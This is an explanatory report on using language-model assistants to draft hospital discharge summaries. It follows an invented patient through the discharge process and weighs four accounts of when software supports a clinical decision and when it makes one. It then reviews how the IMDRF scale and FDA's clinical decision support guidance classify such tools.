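# Language-model assistants in hospital discharge planning: where decision support ends and medical decision making begins

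## What happens at discharge, and what the assistant does

At discharge, a hospital ends a patient's stay and hands the care over to the patient and to doctors outside, usually a general practitioner (GP) or other family doctor. Much of the work consists of reading the record of the stay, deciding which facts still matter, and writing them down for people who were not there. Hospitals now give part of this work to language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A discharge assistant reads the patient's record and produces summaries, drafts, or flags for contradictions, such as one between a prescribed drug and a recorded allergy. A clinician (a licensed doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other health professional) then checks the output and signs it off.

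Formally, the assistant supports decisions that the clinician makes. But the assistant's draft includes only some of the facts from a long record, and a clinician short of time may change nothing in it. It is then hard to say who made the decision, and hospitals and regulators need some answer before they can say how much checking is enough. The answer depends largely on exactly what happens at discharge and what the software does.

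### An invented patient

The patient in this example is invented. She is 74 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, so she takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots. She came into hospital with pneumonia and is due to go home.

Her allergy is listed as "penicillin, reaction unknown", but according to a 2019 letter she took a course of amoxicillin, a penicillin, without reaction. Her discharge medicines include co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic that contains amoxicillin. The ward stopped her ibuprofen, a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely in someone on apixaban, but it is still on her home medication list. A radiologist's report also recommends a repeat scan for a lung nodule, a small spot that is usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer.

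### From the ward to the GP

The senior doctor responsible for her normally has to judge first whether she is fit to leave. The doctor looks at her breathing, temperature and blood tests, and relies on nurses and therapists to say whether she can manage at home. PSNet's *Readmissions and Adverse Events After Discharge* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of a US government agency, describes judging whether a patient can manage at home as difficult and as work for several professions together. Hospitals also need the bed. *Diagnostic Informatics* names pressure on doctors to shorten stays as one reason patients leave before their test results are back.

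The next step is medication reconciliation, which means comparing the patient's medicines before, during and after the stay and resolving every difference. A doctor, pharmacist or nurse does it, depending on the hospital. For the invented patient, someone has to take the ibuprofen off her home list and tell her and her GP why, confirm that the apixaban continues, and check the co-amoxiclav against the allergy entry. Small mistakes at this step can do a lot of harm. *Implementation of a pharmacist‑led discharge intervention to improve medication information handover* gives the example of a patient whose directions say to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly.

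The discharge summary records, for the next clinician, what happened in hospital and what must be done now. It covers diagnoses, the course of the stay, medicines, allergies, results and the plan. One clinician, often a junior one, usually writes it and may have seen only part of the stay. Goldsmith (2026) explains in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* that the job is slow because the facts are scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and results, and about 80% of the electronic record is free text, which is hard to sort or filter. A single summary can take 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, and a ward may send several patients home in a day.

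The patient gets her own instructions, in plainer language. A doctor or nurse writes them, and a nurse often goes through them with her shortly before she leaves. According to PSNet, she and her family should by then understand her diagnosis, what follow-up she needs, and whom to contact if something goes wrong.

Follow-up happens after the hospital team has moved on to other patients. Staff at the GP's practice read the discharge summary and carry out its requests. *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults* (Klepacz, Long and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 263 patients aged 65 and over at seven English practices. The summaries for 160 of these patients included requests for the practice. There were 551 requests in total, 384 of them for changes to medicines.

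Responsibility for unfinished tests is much less clear. Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, surveyed 50 doctors at one American children's hospital and asked whether it was clear who should follow up on results that arrive after discharge. Only five said it was always or often clear. The invented patient's repeat scan is a similar task, and it may well be nobody's responsibility unless the summary assigns it.

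### Harm after discharge without an assistant

The classic figure for injuries after discharge comes from *The incidence and severity of adverse events affecting patients after discharge* (2003). Researchers followed 400 consecutive patients sent home from one teaching hospital, interviewed them by telephone about three weeks later, and had doctors judge independently whether medical care had injured them. The doctors found such injuries, called adverse events, in 76 patients (19%). About two-thirds of the adverse events came from drugs. Errors had caused the injuries in 23 patients, and better care could have made the injuries milder in another 24. PSNet puts the share that could have been prevented or made milder at nearly three-quarters, which is higher than the study's 47 out of 76 (62%).

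Klepacz and colleagues report the newest British figures, which cover patients discharged between October 2022 and October 2023. For 33 (20.6%) of the 160 patients whose discharge summaries asked the practice to do something, the practice left at least one request undone without explanation. Seven patients (4.4% of the 160) were harmed as a result, and five of them were readmitted to hospital. Most of the 50 missed requests concerned medicines, typically a new long-term drug that the practice never added to the patient's repeat prescriptions. Some of the requests had been unclear.

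The fall from 19% to 4.4% is not evidence of progress, because the 2003 researchers counted injuries from any medical care, while Klepacz's team counted only harm from requests left undone. Some of the lapses may also have been sound decisions that nobody wrote down. The same team's study ten years earlier is a fairer comparison, and between the two studies the share of patients aged 75 and over with an error fell from 45.5% to 21.5%. The team also cites a figure of 15% for older adults harmed by medicines in general within eight weeks of discharge.

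Counts of medication discrepancies are far higher and depend heavily on what researchers count. *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions* defines an unintentional discrepancy as a difference nobody intended between what the patient takes and what the clinician's list shows. It cites the World Health Organization's view that almost all patients have one when they move between care settings. *Unintentional medication discrepancies at care transitions*, a study of critically ill older adults, found that 339 patients (64%) had at least one at some point from admission to discharge. Of these, 165 (49%) had one at discharge. Nearly all the discrepancies were medicines left off a list.

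More medication discrepancies arise once patients are home. *Pharmacist-led hospital intervention reduces unintentional patient-generated medication discrepancies after hospital discharge* compared the discharge letters of 254 patients with what they were taking 30 days later and found differences for 81.5%. Doctors had made nearly half of the changes, and patients had made many others on purpose. However, 70 of the 118 patients who had ordinary care had unintentionally departed from the letter, compared with 20 of the 136 who had a pharmacist's help. Ordinary measures can evidently prevent much of the harm. Alqenae, Steinke and Keers (2020), in *Prevalence and nature of medication errors and medication-related harm following discharge*, reviewed 54 studies and concluded that over half of patients experience a medication error after leaving hospital.

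Lost test results are the other well-documented problem. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* recounts findings by Roy and colleagues that later papers still rely on: 41% of patients left with at least one result outstanding, 9.4% of those results called for action, and more than 60% of the discharging doctors did not know about them. Krishnasamy and colleagues cite a review in which hospitals failed to follow up between 20% and 61% of test results for discharged patients. They also describe their own case, in which a night-shift doctor ordered a urine culture for a child due to go home the next day, and the discharging team did not know about it. The culture grew bacteria, nobody acted, and several days later the child came back with a severe infection and needed intensive care before recovering.

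### How the assistant makes a draft

Imperial College Healthcare, a National Health Service (NHS) trust with five hospitals in northwest London, built an assistant whose workings Goldsmith describes in unusual detail. The team first watched junior doctors write discharge summaries and noted which documents they opened, in what order, and what they took from each. Four of these doctors then designed the system with data scientists and engineers.

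The assistant first retrieves information from the patient's hospital record, which contains structured fields, such as the allergy list or a blood result, and free text, such as a ward-round note or a letter. Imperial's software worked from free text. It collected the clinical documents filed under the number that identifies a hospital stay, then removed formatting codes and stock phrases. After a first trial, the team also excluded some material that the doctors considered less informative, including certain nursing notes and notes of board rounds (brief staff meetings about each patient's progress). The team held back any existing discharge summaries for use in the evaluation.

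These choices limit the information the model receives. The invented patient's 2019 letter is not from her current stay, so a search like Imperial's would not find it. The model might receive an admission note recording a "penicillin allergy" but no evidence against it.

Next the software joins the notes into one long text in the order staff created them. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Imperial used, could take in at most 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the notes from some stays exceeded that limit. For those stays, the software cut the text into five overlapping pieces, had the model remove repetitions from each without changing the wording or the order, and put the results back together. So for the longest stays, which are often the most complicated, the model wrote its summary from notes it had already shortened.

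The notes then go into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. Imperial used a template with fixed instructions and a slot for one patient's notes. The instructions called for two sections, a "clinical summary" and a "plan and requested actions", in a form that follows British professional guidance and the NHS standard for discharge summaries. The model also had to spell out abbreviations, which is hard because "PT" in a hospital note, for example, can mean physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a clotting test) or simply "patient". From the second round on, the prompt included four worked examples. Each doctor had chosen one from the better results of the first round. The model's standard content filter refused some of the prompts because it classed language in them as violent, and the team had to reconfigure it.

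For the trial, the doctors picked 52 hospital stays of patients they had treated. The team used 43 to develop the prompt over three rounds and reserved nine for a final test. A doctor with the source notes available answered questions about each draft, including "would you be willing to sign your name to it?"

| | First round (43 drafts) | Second round (39 drafts) | Final test (9 drafts) |
|---|---|---|---|
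| Yes | 23 | 21 | 3 |
| Yes, with minor changes | not offered | 11 | 5 |
| No | 20 | 7 | 1 |

Refusals fell from 47% to 18% between the first two rounds, and Goldsmith suggests that the new prompt may have helped. But the first round's form had no middle answer, and the share of plain yeses barely changed, from 53% to 54%, so the change in the form could account for much of the improvement. In the final test, eight of nine drafts were acceptable as written or with small corrections. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and each case had only one reviewer. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, already old when the study came out in July 2026.

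In three of the nine test cases, the doctors said they would need to ask the team that had treated the patient, because the record did not contain enough information. Staff rarely write down that they have finished a task, so the model had to infer which tasks were still open and was often wrong. Advice that a specialist gives by telephone may never reach the record, and a better model would not help with information that is missing from it. Goldsmith cites earlier work by Ando and colleagues, who traced 39% of the information in discharge summaries to sources outside the record, and up to 11% to the doctor's memory.

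### Where the draft appears

Imperial's drafts never entered a live record. The doctors read them in a secure research system and filled in a spreadsheet. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a later, larger study, for which the team designed an application. A clinician would review and edit each of its drafts before the formal sign-off that puts the draft into effect.

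Other hospitals already use assistants in daily work, and the output reaches clinicians in different ways. Healthcare Purchasing News reports that 11 physicians on one unit at Stanford got a secure email each morning with a new summary for every patient. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital. Clinicians question it in conversation, and it draws on structured patient data as well as documents; 1,028 people used it over five months. According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026), NHS England has put a drafting tool into service at two London trusts, where the model writes only parts of the summary.

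### Three ways for a draft to be wrong

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) checked drafts for three kinds of error, and the invented patient's record provides an example of each.

An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the record that the draft leaves out, such as a repeat scan.

A fabrication, which most researchers call a hallucination, is a statement in a draft that has no basis in the record, such as a date for that scan when nobody has booked it.

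An inaccuracy is a statement that has a basis in the record but reports it wrongly. For example, the draft lists ibuprofen among her current medicines because it is still on her home list, although the ward stopped it.

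## Support and decision: four ways to tell them apart

### What counts as a decision

A clinical decision is a choice between two or more options that takes effect for a patient. Continuing the invented patient's apixaban is a decision because someone could have stopped it, whereas copying her date of birth into her discharge summary involves no choice. A doctor who wonders aloud whether the patient still needs co-amoxiclav has not made a decision until they change the prescription or let it stand.

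Decision support means giving a clinician information or options and leaving the selection to them. A textbook clearly fits this definition, but a discharge assistant is harder to classify because the option that takes effect is often in its draft before any clinician looks at it. The clinician may then spend ten minutes checking the draft or two seconds approving it. One can judge who made the selection by the form of the software's output, by who has authority, by the stage of the task that the software performs, or by its actual influence on the result. These four approaches often lead to different conclusions about the same software.

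### The form of the output

The simplest test is whether the software displays options or a directive. Software that lists options supports a decision, because somebody still has to pick one, whereas software that gives a directive, such as "stop ibuprofen", makes the decision itself. Anyone can apply this test without watching clinicians at work. The difference is real, because a doctor has to compare three listed antibiotics but can simply follow a single instruction.

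A dose calculator is a problem for this account. The kidneys clear much of the antibiotic co-amoxiclav, so prescribers give less of it to patients whose kidneys work poorly. The doctor enters the patient's age, weight, sex and creatinine (a waste product whose blood level indicates how well the kidneys filter), and the calculator returns a single dose. This has the form of a directive, yet hardly anyone would say that the calculator decided the patient's treatment. The doctor judged that the infection needed an antibiotic, chose the drug, and could redo the calculation on paper.

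A defender of this account can answer that a directive is a decision only if it settles something that was still open. By using the calculator, the doctor adopted a published dosing rule, and only arithmetic remained. This answer handles the calculator, but it means we can no longer classify a tool by looking at the screen alone, which was the account's main attraction. The screen does not show what the doctor had already settled. A language model that writes "co-amoxiclav, reduced dose" produces the same kind of output as the calculator, even though the doctor may not have chosen a rule beforehand. A list of options can also mislead, for instance when the software has preselected one.

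### The person with authority

Hospitals mostly work on the principle that whoever signs decides. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, a paper on fertility treatment, says that software for clinicians has settled over two decades on a model in which "the tool advises, the clinician decides" and nobody doubts who is responsible. The principle makes sense because somebody has to answer for what happens to the patient, and a signature identifies that person. A draft is also only text until someone signs it. If a decision is a selection that takes effect, it seems natural to credit it to the person who makes it take effect.

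Suppose a doctor with six patients to send home opens the invented patient's draft, scrolls to the end and signs. The draft still lists the ibuprofen that the ward stopped, and the patient goes home and takes it with her apixaban. The doctor authorised the ibuprofen and is accountable for it, but it is odd to say that the doctor selected it, because the doctor did not know it was there and would have signed just as readily if the draft had left it out.

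A doctor who signs a draft unread does make a decision, which is to trust the assistant, and may have sound reasons for it if the assistant has been right many times. But that is a single decision about the whole draft, and the doctor never considered whether this patient should take ibuprofen.

Among people, too, authority is a better guide to who must answer for a decision than to who made it. *Shared decision-making with older people on TReatment Escalation planning for Acute deterioration*, an ethnographic study of hospital doctors, describes a morning handover at which the night registrar (a doctor in specialist training) mentions that a very sick patient is now in intensive care. The consultant, the senior doctor, replies that hospital policy is to call the consultant about every such admission, and mentions a possible complaint. By then the patient had already been moved, and the consultant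 would have had to answer for a choice that the night staff had apparently made alone.

### The stage of the task

Some software acts without anyone signing for the action. Suppose a doctor orders co-amoxiclav, and an alert in the prescribing system blocks the order because the patient's allergy field contains "penicillin". Nobody signed for the block, so the authority account is of little use here, though we could perhaps use it to attribute the block to the pharmacists who wrote the rule.

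An account based on the work that the software does can handle this case. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages of a task, and a machine can take over any of them:

- **Acquiring information:** collecting the order, the allergy entry and, with luck, the 2019 letter about amoxicillin.
- **Analysing it:** recognising that co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin and that the letter casts doubt on the allergy.
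- **Selecting an action:** choosing whether to give the drug, replace it or ask the patient first.
- **Carrying it out:** sending the order to the pharmacy, or stopping it.

Each stage can be automated to a different degree. When selection is automated at a low level, the machine offers the clinician several actions. At a higher level it acts unless someone vetoes the action, and at the highest it acts alone. On the stage account, software supports decisions while it acquires and analyses information, and makes them once it selects an action or carries one out.

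Parasuraman and his co-authors meant their model to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. Someone classifying an assistant can usually identify the stage of each function from the design, before anyone uses the product. The codes American doctors use to bill for their services rest on a similar idea. According to *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, the codes classify software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous by comparing the machine's work with the physician's. Assistive software only detects relevant data and leaves the analysis and interpretation to the physician.

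The stage and authority accounts classify much existing software differently. Magrabi, Lyell and Coiera (2023), in *Automation in Contemporary Clinical Information Systems*, reviewed 62 studies of artificial intelligence in clinical settings, published in 2021 and 2022. The software selected a decision in 39 of them and analysed information in 15. Yet the reviewers classed 65% of the systems as assistive, which in their scheme means that a clinician must confirm or approve the output. At least 17 of the 62 systems must therefore both select a decision and require a clinician's confirmation or approval, so they count as decision-making under the stage account and as decision support under the authority account.

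The blocking alert also counts against the stage account, which seemed to handle it well. The alert belongs to the last stage because the software carries out an action. But if the doctor can override it with two clicks and always does, it adds a few seconds and doesn't change the prescription. If an override needs a senior pharmacist who has gone home, the patient leaves with a different antibiotic. The stage is the same in both cases. Magrabi and her colleagues describe a real system with a similar problem, which alerted radiologists to emergency scans with a suspected blood clot in the lung. It detected 80% of the clots and correctly cleared 95% of the scans without one, but nine months after its introduction, radiologists were reporting no faster and patients were not moving through the department any sooner.

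Early stages can also matter more than the account suggests. If an assistant only collects documents and misses the 2019 letter, the doctor has no reason to question the allergy.

Each stage also has levels, so a block that anyone can override counts as a lower level of automation than one that nobody can. That helps with the alert, provided whoever classifies it knows how the override works in practice and not just that one exists. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models built on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that these models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real workplaces. A busy hospital ward is surely a complex system. The stages are useful for describing which work the hospital has handed over, but they do not show how far that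 work determines the outcome.

### Actual influence

On the remaining approach, the influence account, software makes a decision if the result would have been the same without the clinician's judgement. A doctor who signs the draft unread has let the assistant decide about the ibuprofen, while one who picks co-amoxiclav and uses a calculator for the dose has decided about the antibiotic. This account focuses on what matters to the patient, which is whether she takes ibuprofen with her apixaban, however the software is labelled.

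The European Union's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a December 2023 case about credit. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The German company SCHUFA calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court treated the score itself as a decision because a poor one led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, thinks the ruling could allow some medical software to be treated the same way, but finds the position of tools that only advise much less clear. Clinicians may trust such a tool over their own judgement, but they do not always follow it, so their involvement would probably have to be assessed case by case.

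An ordinary handover shows a problem with this account. A junior doctor tells the consultant that the invented patient is fit to go home, that her apixaban should continue and that she should stay off ibuprofen. The consultant asks about her oxygen level, thinks it over and agrees. The result would have been the same without the consultant's judgement, so the account, read literally, makes the junior doctor the only decision maker. It would likewise recognise only one decision maker whenever two competent people agree. It also has the strange result that the more often an assistant's drafts are right, the more decisions it would seem to have made, because clinicians would have less to change however carefully they read.

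The test should be whether the consultant would have changed a bad plan, not whether they changed this one. If the consultant would have objected to a proposal from the junior doctor to restart the ibuprofen, then the consultant took part in the decision, even though this plan needed no correction. The same test applies to a clinician who reviews a draft. Researchers can carry it out, at least roughly, by putting errors into drafts and counting how many remain after sign-off.

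In this amended form, influence is a matter of degree, depends on both the software and its reviewers, and can differ between kinds of error. A pharmacist might catch nearly every wrong dose but overlook a missing request for a repeat scan. The assistant would then be supporting decisions about medicines but in effect making the one about the scan.

Of the four accounts, this one best fits the definition of a decision, because someone who would have approved any draft has not selected the one they approved. This account is also by far the hardest to apply, since it depends on what people would have done.

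### The regulators' scale

Regulators have mostly preferred facts they can establish in advance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, set out a scale in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The scale grades software by how significant its information is for the healthcare decision and how serious the patient's situation is.

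There are three levels of significance. Information *informs* clinical management if it will not trigger an immediate or near-term action, for example because it only lists treatment options or gathers relevant facts. It *drives* clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping clinicians use a medicine safely or picking up early signs of disease. At the top level, information *to treat or diagnose* will trigger an immediate or near-term action.

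| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. It includes software that analyses brain images in acute stroke, where doctors must quickly tell a clot from a bleed. An app that calculates mealtime insulin for people with diabetes is in category II. Like the kidney calculator, it returns a single number, but the Forum classes it as driving management because it aids treatment of a condition that is not normally time-critical.

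The Forum offered the scale as a common vocabulary, not a legal classification, and national laws have their own tests. A later Forum document on the specific risks of medical software (IMDRF, 2025) builds on the scale.

The definitions can be applied to a discharge assistant, assuming it counts as a medical device, although the 2014 examples do not include one. A summary of the record gathers relevant facts, so it fits "inform". An allergy flag helps clinicians use a medicine safely, so it fits "drive", and a flag that also blocks the order comes close to the top level because the action is immediate. Draft instructions for the patient are harder to classify. If they only put the clinician's plan into plain words, "inform" seems right. But the patient may act on them the same evening, and if the assistant itself supplied a dose or a warning, "drive" is the lowest level that fits.

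The Forum's "serious" row is for groups of patients who are not fragile, and software meant for several situations takes the highest category that applies. An assistant for a whole hospital will be used for frail patients, so on this reading the summary falls in category II, the flag in III and the instructions in II or III. Each is one category higher than in the "serious" row, which seems right for a patient recovering from pneumonia considered alone.

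None of these categories depends directly on whether anybody reads the output. The Forum's working group did list how far users rely on the output, and how well they can detect an error in it, among the things that affect patient safety. But it based the scale only on what a manufacturer can put into a statement of intended use, and reliance did not become a factor of its own. A draft that IMDRF (2014) presented in March of that year came closer to the influence account. Its top type covered information that served as the "primary or the only information (sole determinant)" for treatment or diagnosis. Whether information fits that description depends on what else the clinician looks at. The final version, six months later, defined the top level by immediate or near-term action instead.

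### One product, two wards

Suppose a hospital installs the same assistant on two wards, with the same model, the same prompt and the same access to records. On the ward for older people, a pharmacist compares every draft with the record before the doctor signs. On the short-stay unit, one doctor signs drafts between emergencies. Over a year, 100 drafts on each ward wrongly list a stopped medicine as current. Staff correct 95 of them on the ward for older people and five on the short-stay unit. (The numbers are as invented as the patient.)

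According to the influence account, the assistant supports decisions about these medicines on the ward for older people but makes them on the short-stay unit. Whether the invented patient goes home with ibuprofen on her list therefore depends mostly on which ward had a free bed. Even on the careful ward, five errors got through, and the assistant's selection took effect for those five patients.

Real clinicians also differ in whether they use such software at all. Magrabi and her colleagues describe an emergency department in Argentina where, over five months, doctors used an assistant for reading chest X-rays in only 15% of examinations, so it is unlikely to have decided much in the other 85%.

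A hospital can manage this variation because it can see which ward has the problem and send a pharmacist there. A regulator has a harder task because it must classify the product before any ward has used it, when there is no influence to measure. Once the product is in use, its influence depends on staffing and habits that the manufacturer does not control. Two hospitals might need different classifications for the same product, and the right classification could change when a pharmacist goes on leave. Better software could even end up in a higher class if clinicians who have seen hundreds of good drafts stop checking new ones closely.

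Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, identify the same mismatch in European law, where the line between informing and driving a decision rests on the product's intended purpose, but its influence depends on how people behave. On what they call a formalist reading, only the manufacturer's declared purpose counts. This gives everyone certainty, but it lets a manufacturer avoid regulation by describing its software as merely advisory. Khan and Saeed prefer a functional reading, which also considers the software's capacity to influence decisions about individual patients. They limit it to software that works on an individual patient's data and to influence that is reasonably foreseeable in the product's intended setting. A tool that moves scans with suspected disease up a radiologist's worklist might then count as a device, while a dashboard of total patient numbers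 would not.

Foreseeable influence is probably the best substitute available, because a regulator can consider it before the product goes on sale. But the regulator still has to decide which ward to assume. Almost any discharge assistant would count as support if the regulator assumes the ward for older people. Assuming the short-stay unit would instead make almost all of them decision makers, including those that hospitals supervise well.

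Evidence from actual use could correct a wrong guess. MobiHealthNews' *FDA floats new draft guidance* reports on draft guidance that the Forum wrote and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put forward. The guidance would let a manufacturer sell software to "inform", collect evidence while clinicians use it, and then rely on that evidence to claim that it can "drive" or "diagnose". This procedure suits a manufacturer that wants to claim more for its product, but it would not detect the change in the short-stay unit, where the manufacturer's claim stays the same and the doctor has stopped reading the assistant's drafts.

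## How device law draws the line in the United States, the European Union and Britain

Device law classifies software mainly by what the manufacturer intends it to do, not by its actual influence on a ward. If the intended purpose makes an assistant a medical device, the manufacturer must meet legal requirements on safety and evidence, often before the first sale. Otherwise, the hospital is left to do most of the checking. The United States, the European Union and Britain all start from intended purpose, but they classify the same discharge functions differently.

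### Four criteria in American law

American law defines a device broadly enough to cover software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016 Congress excluded some software from that definition by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paragraph (1)(E) deals with decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the agency's current reading of that paragraph. This guidance was issued on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from September 2022, and was reissued with a small correction on 29 January. It is not binding, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

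A software function falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional ("HCP" in FDA's texts) about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
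4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the manufacturer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

FDA applies the criteria to each function separately, so one discharge assistant can contain some functions that are devices and others that are not.

Software that works from text usually meets Criterion 1. The radiologist's report on the invented patient's lung nodule is medical information, so an assistant may repeat its recommendation for another scan, but software that measured the nodule on the scan itself would fail the criterion. Numbers are harder to classify, because a single blood result counts as information but repeated measurements can form a pattern. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration, even when the readings are already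 in the patient's record. Suppose a draft states that the patient's oxygen level has been stable for 24 hours. If the model copied this from a ward-round note, the software can still meet Criterion 1. If the model worked it out from the hourly readings, it may have analysed a pattern, and a doctor reading the draft could not tell which it had done.

Criterion 2 covers the patient's record and general sources such as textbooks, guidelines and approved drug labelling. FDA expects the relevance of patient information to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", and general medical information to be verified and reliable. A language model is trained on text of varying quality, so if it adds a dose that no clinician wrote down, nobody can trace the dose to a source. In a similar FDA example, software that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a diagnosis stays under oversight if nobody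 can verify that the information behind the diagnosis comes from accepted sources. A developer could avoid the problem by having the assistant take any dose it adds from the current drug label and cite the label.

FDA lists "discharge papers" among the functions that can meet Criterion 3, along with drug-allergy notifications and medication reconciliation. In FDA's detailed examples, the allergy function compares the patient's information with current labelling or peer-reviewed sources. The discharge function collects possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up after an operation, and a clinician then assembles the papers. Under reconciliation, FDA describes an alert about a duplicate test order and a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin.

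None of these examples involves software deciding which of two medicine lists is right. A flag that ibuprofen is still on the home list although the ward stopped it would fit among them. An assistant that removes the ibuprofen without flagging it and writes a new list does more than any of them describes. FDA's only change to the list of examples in 2026 was to add one about chemotherapy, so the discharge-papers example is older than ChatGPT. Whoever wrote it was probably not thinking of a fluent draft that could go to the GP unchanged.

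### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

A list of treatment options meets Criterion 3, even if the software ranks them, but a specific output or directive does not. Under the 2022 version, software that named one drug was therefore a device, even if the doctor was free to ignore the recommendation. A developer could avoid this classification by adding weaker alternatives to the best answer, though that would have done little to make the software safer.

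FDA still holds that a single recommendation fails Criterion 3, but it will now use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. This means FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements that legally apply. The function remains a device, and FDA could change this policy without new legislation. At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026), FDA's Aneesh Deoras confirmed that the policy also covers software that returns a single risk score, where one score is clinically appropriate.

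FDA gives no test for when only one option is appropriate, and its own examples apply the phrase loosely. In one, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although many infections can be treated with any of several antibiotics. FDA may have meant only infections that just one antibiotic suits. But several of the examples also require a clinician to review, revise and finalise the output, which suggests that the agency cares at least as much about that step as about the number of acceptable drugs.

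For the invented patient, continuing apixaban may well be the only reasonable course. If the doctor decides to treat the allergy as real, several drugs could replace co-amoxiclav. An assistant meets Criterion 3 if it lists three of them, but not if it writes only one into the draft. On a strict reading, an assistant that writes only one cannot rely on enforcement discretion either, because the other two drugs were also appropriate.

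FDA used to hold that software for time-critical decisions failed both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. Its January 2026 guidance dropped urgency from Criterion 3, and the version reissued on 29 January deleted two leftover references. FDA now considers urgency only under Criterion 4, reasoning that a clinician with no time cannot review the basis of a recommendation.

Enforcement discretion under the new policy is open only to functions that fail Criterion 3 and meet the other criteria. Software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can qualify, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot, because it fails Criterion 4. Deoras added that 24 hours is not a fixed limit and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

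Discharge decisions are rarely urgent in this sense. A doctor with six patients to send home is short of time because of the workload, but each decision could wait an hour. FDA's examples of acceptable software assume a clinician with enough time and training to assess the basis for its recommendations. An assistant designed for such a clinician would keep its regulatory status even on a short-stay unit where one doctor signs drafts between emergencies.

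### What Criterion 4 requires of a language model

To satisfy Criterion 4, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the product's purpose, including the clinicians and patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
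- for each patient, the relevant facts and whatever is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

Developers may take a different approach if clinicians can still review the basis for the software's recommendations. FDA also recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first, so that the detail does not overwhelm the reader.

The guidance mentions AI once, in a list of possible methods, and does not specifically address generative models. When someone raised large language models at the March briefing, Deoras replied that such a function may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The same could be said of any software, so this section next considers what a discharge assistant would have to show.

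**Inputs.** An assistant can list the documents it retrieved and link each sentence of a draft to a source. A doctor who clicks on "ibuprofen" could then see the old home list and look for the note in which the ward stopped the drug. Links can't show the doctor documents the software never retrieved. FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", but an assistant restricted to the current stay, as Imperial's was, would miss the 2019 letter about amoxicillin. It could at least state the restriction on every draft, which would give the doctor a reason to check earlier records.

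**Logic.** The FDA also wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline. A rule-based alert can display its rule. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as it generates an answer, and the explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached the answer.

The statute requires a reviewable basis for the recommendation, and a clinician can often check that without knowing how the model works. The patient's allergy field lists penicillin, co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin, and the drug's label warns against giving it to allergic patients. If those three facts are correct, the flag is justified, however the model arrived at it. A summary is harder to check because it rests on the whole record. If the model leaves out the lung nodule, the draft contains no sentence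 about it for the doctor to check. A language model can therefore probably meet Criterion 4 more easily for an allergy flag than for a summary, although the summary seems the more modest task.

Software can easily report an empty field. The invented patient's allergy field is filled in but omits the reaction, and a developer could instruct the model to flag this. However, unrecorded advice that a specialist gave by telephone leaves no visible gap for the model to detect.

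FDA's guidance describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software still fails Criterion 4, partly because clinicians cannot see how the cases divide among the sites or which variables influenced a recommendation. Companies that make general language models publish little about their training data. A firm that builds a discharge assistant on such a model could still publish the results of its own tests on discharge records, which would arguably be more useful to a ward doctor than details of the training data. The guidance leaves open whether this would be enough to meet Criterion 4.

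FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to check whether clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations. Deoras said the agency has no specific advice on how to design these tests, but it may request the results if it doubts that a product meets Criterion 4. Such testing is the closest the American criteria come to observing what clinicians do with the software.

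### When the software advises the patient

Criterion 3 covers only recommendations to health care professionals. Software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device, however clearly it explains its recommendations, although under other policies the FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements for a low-risk product.

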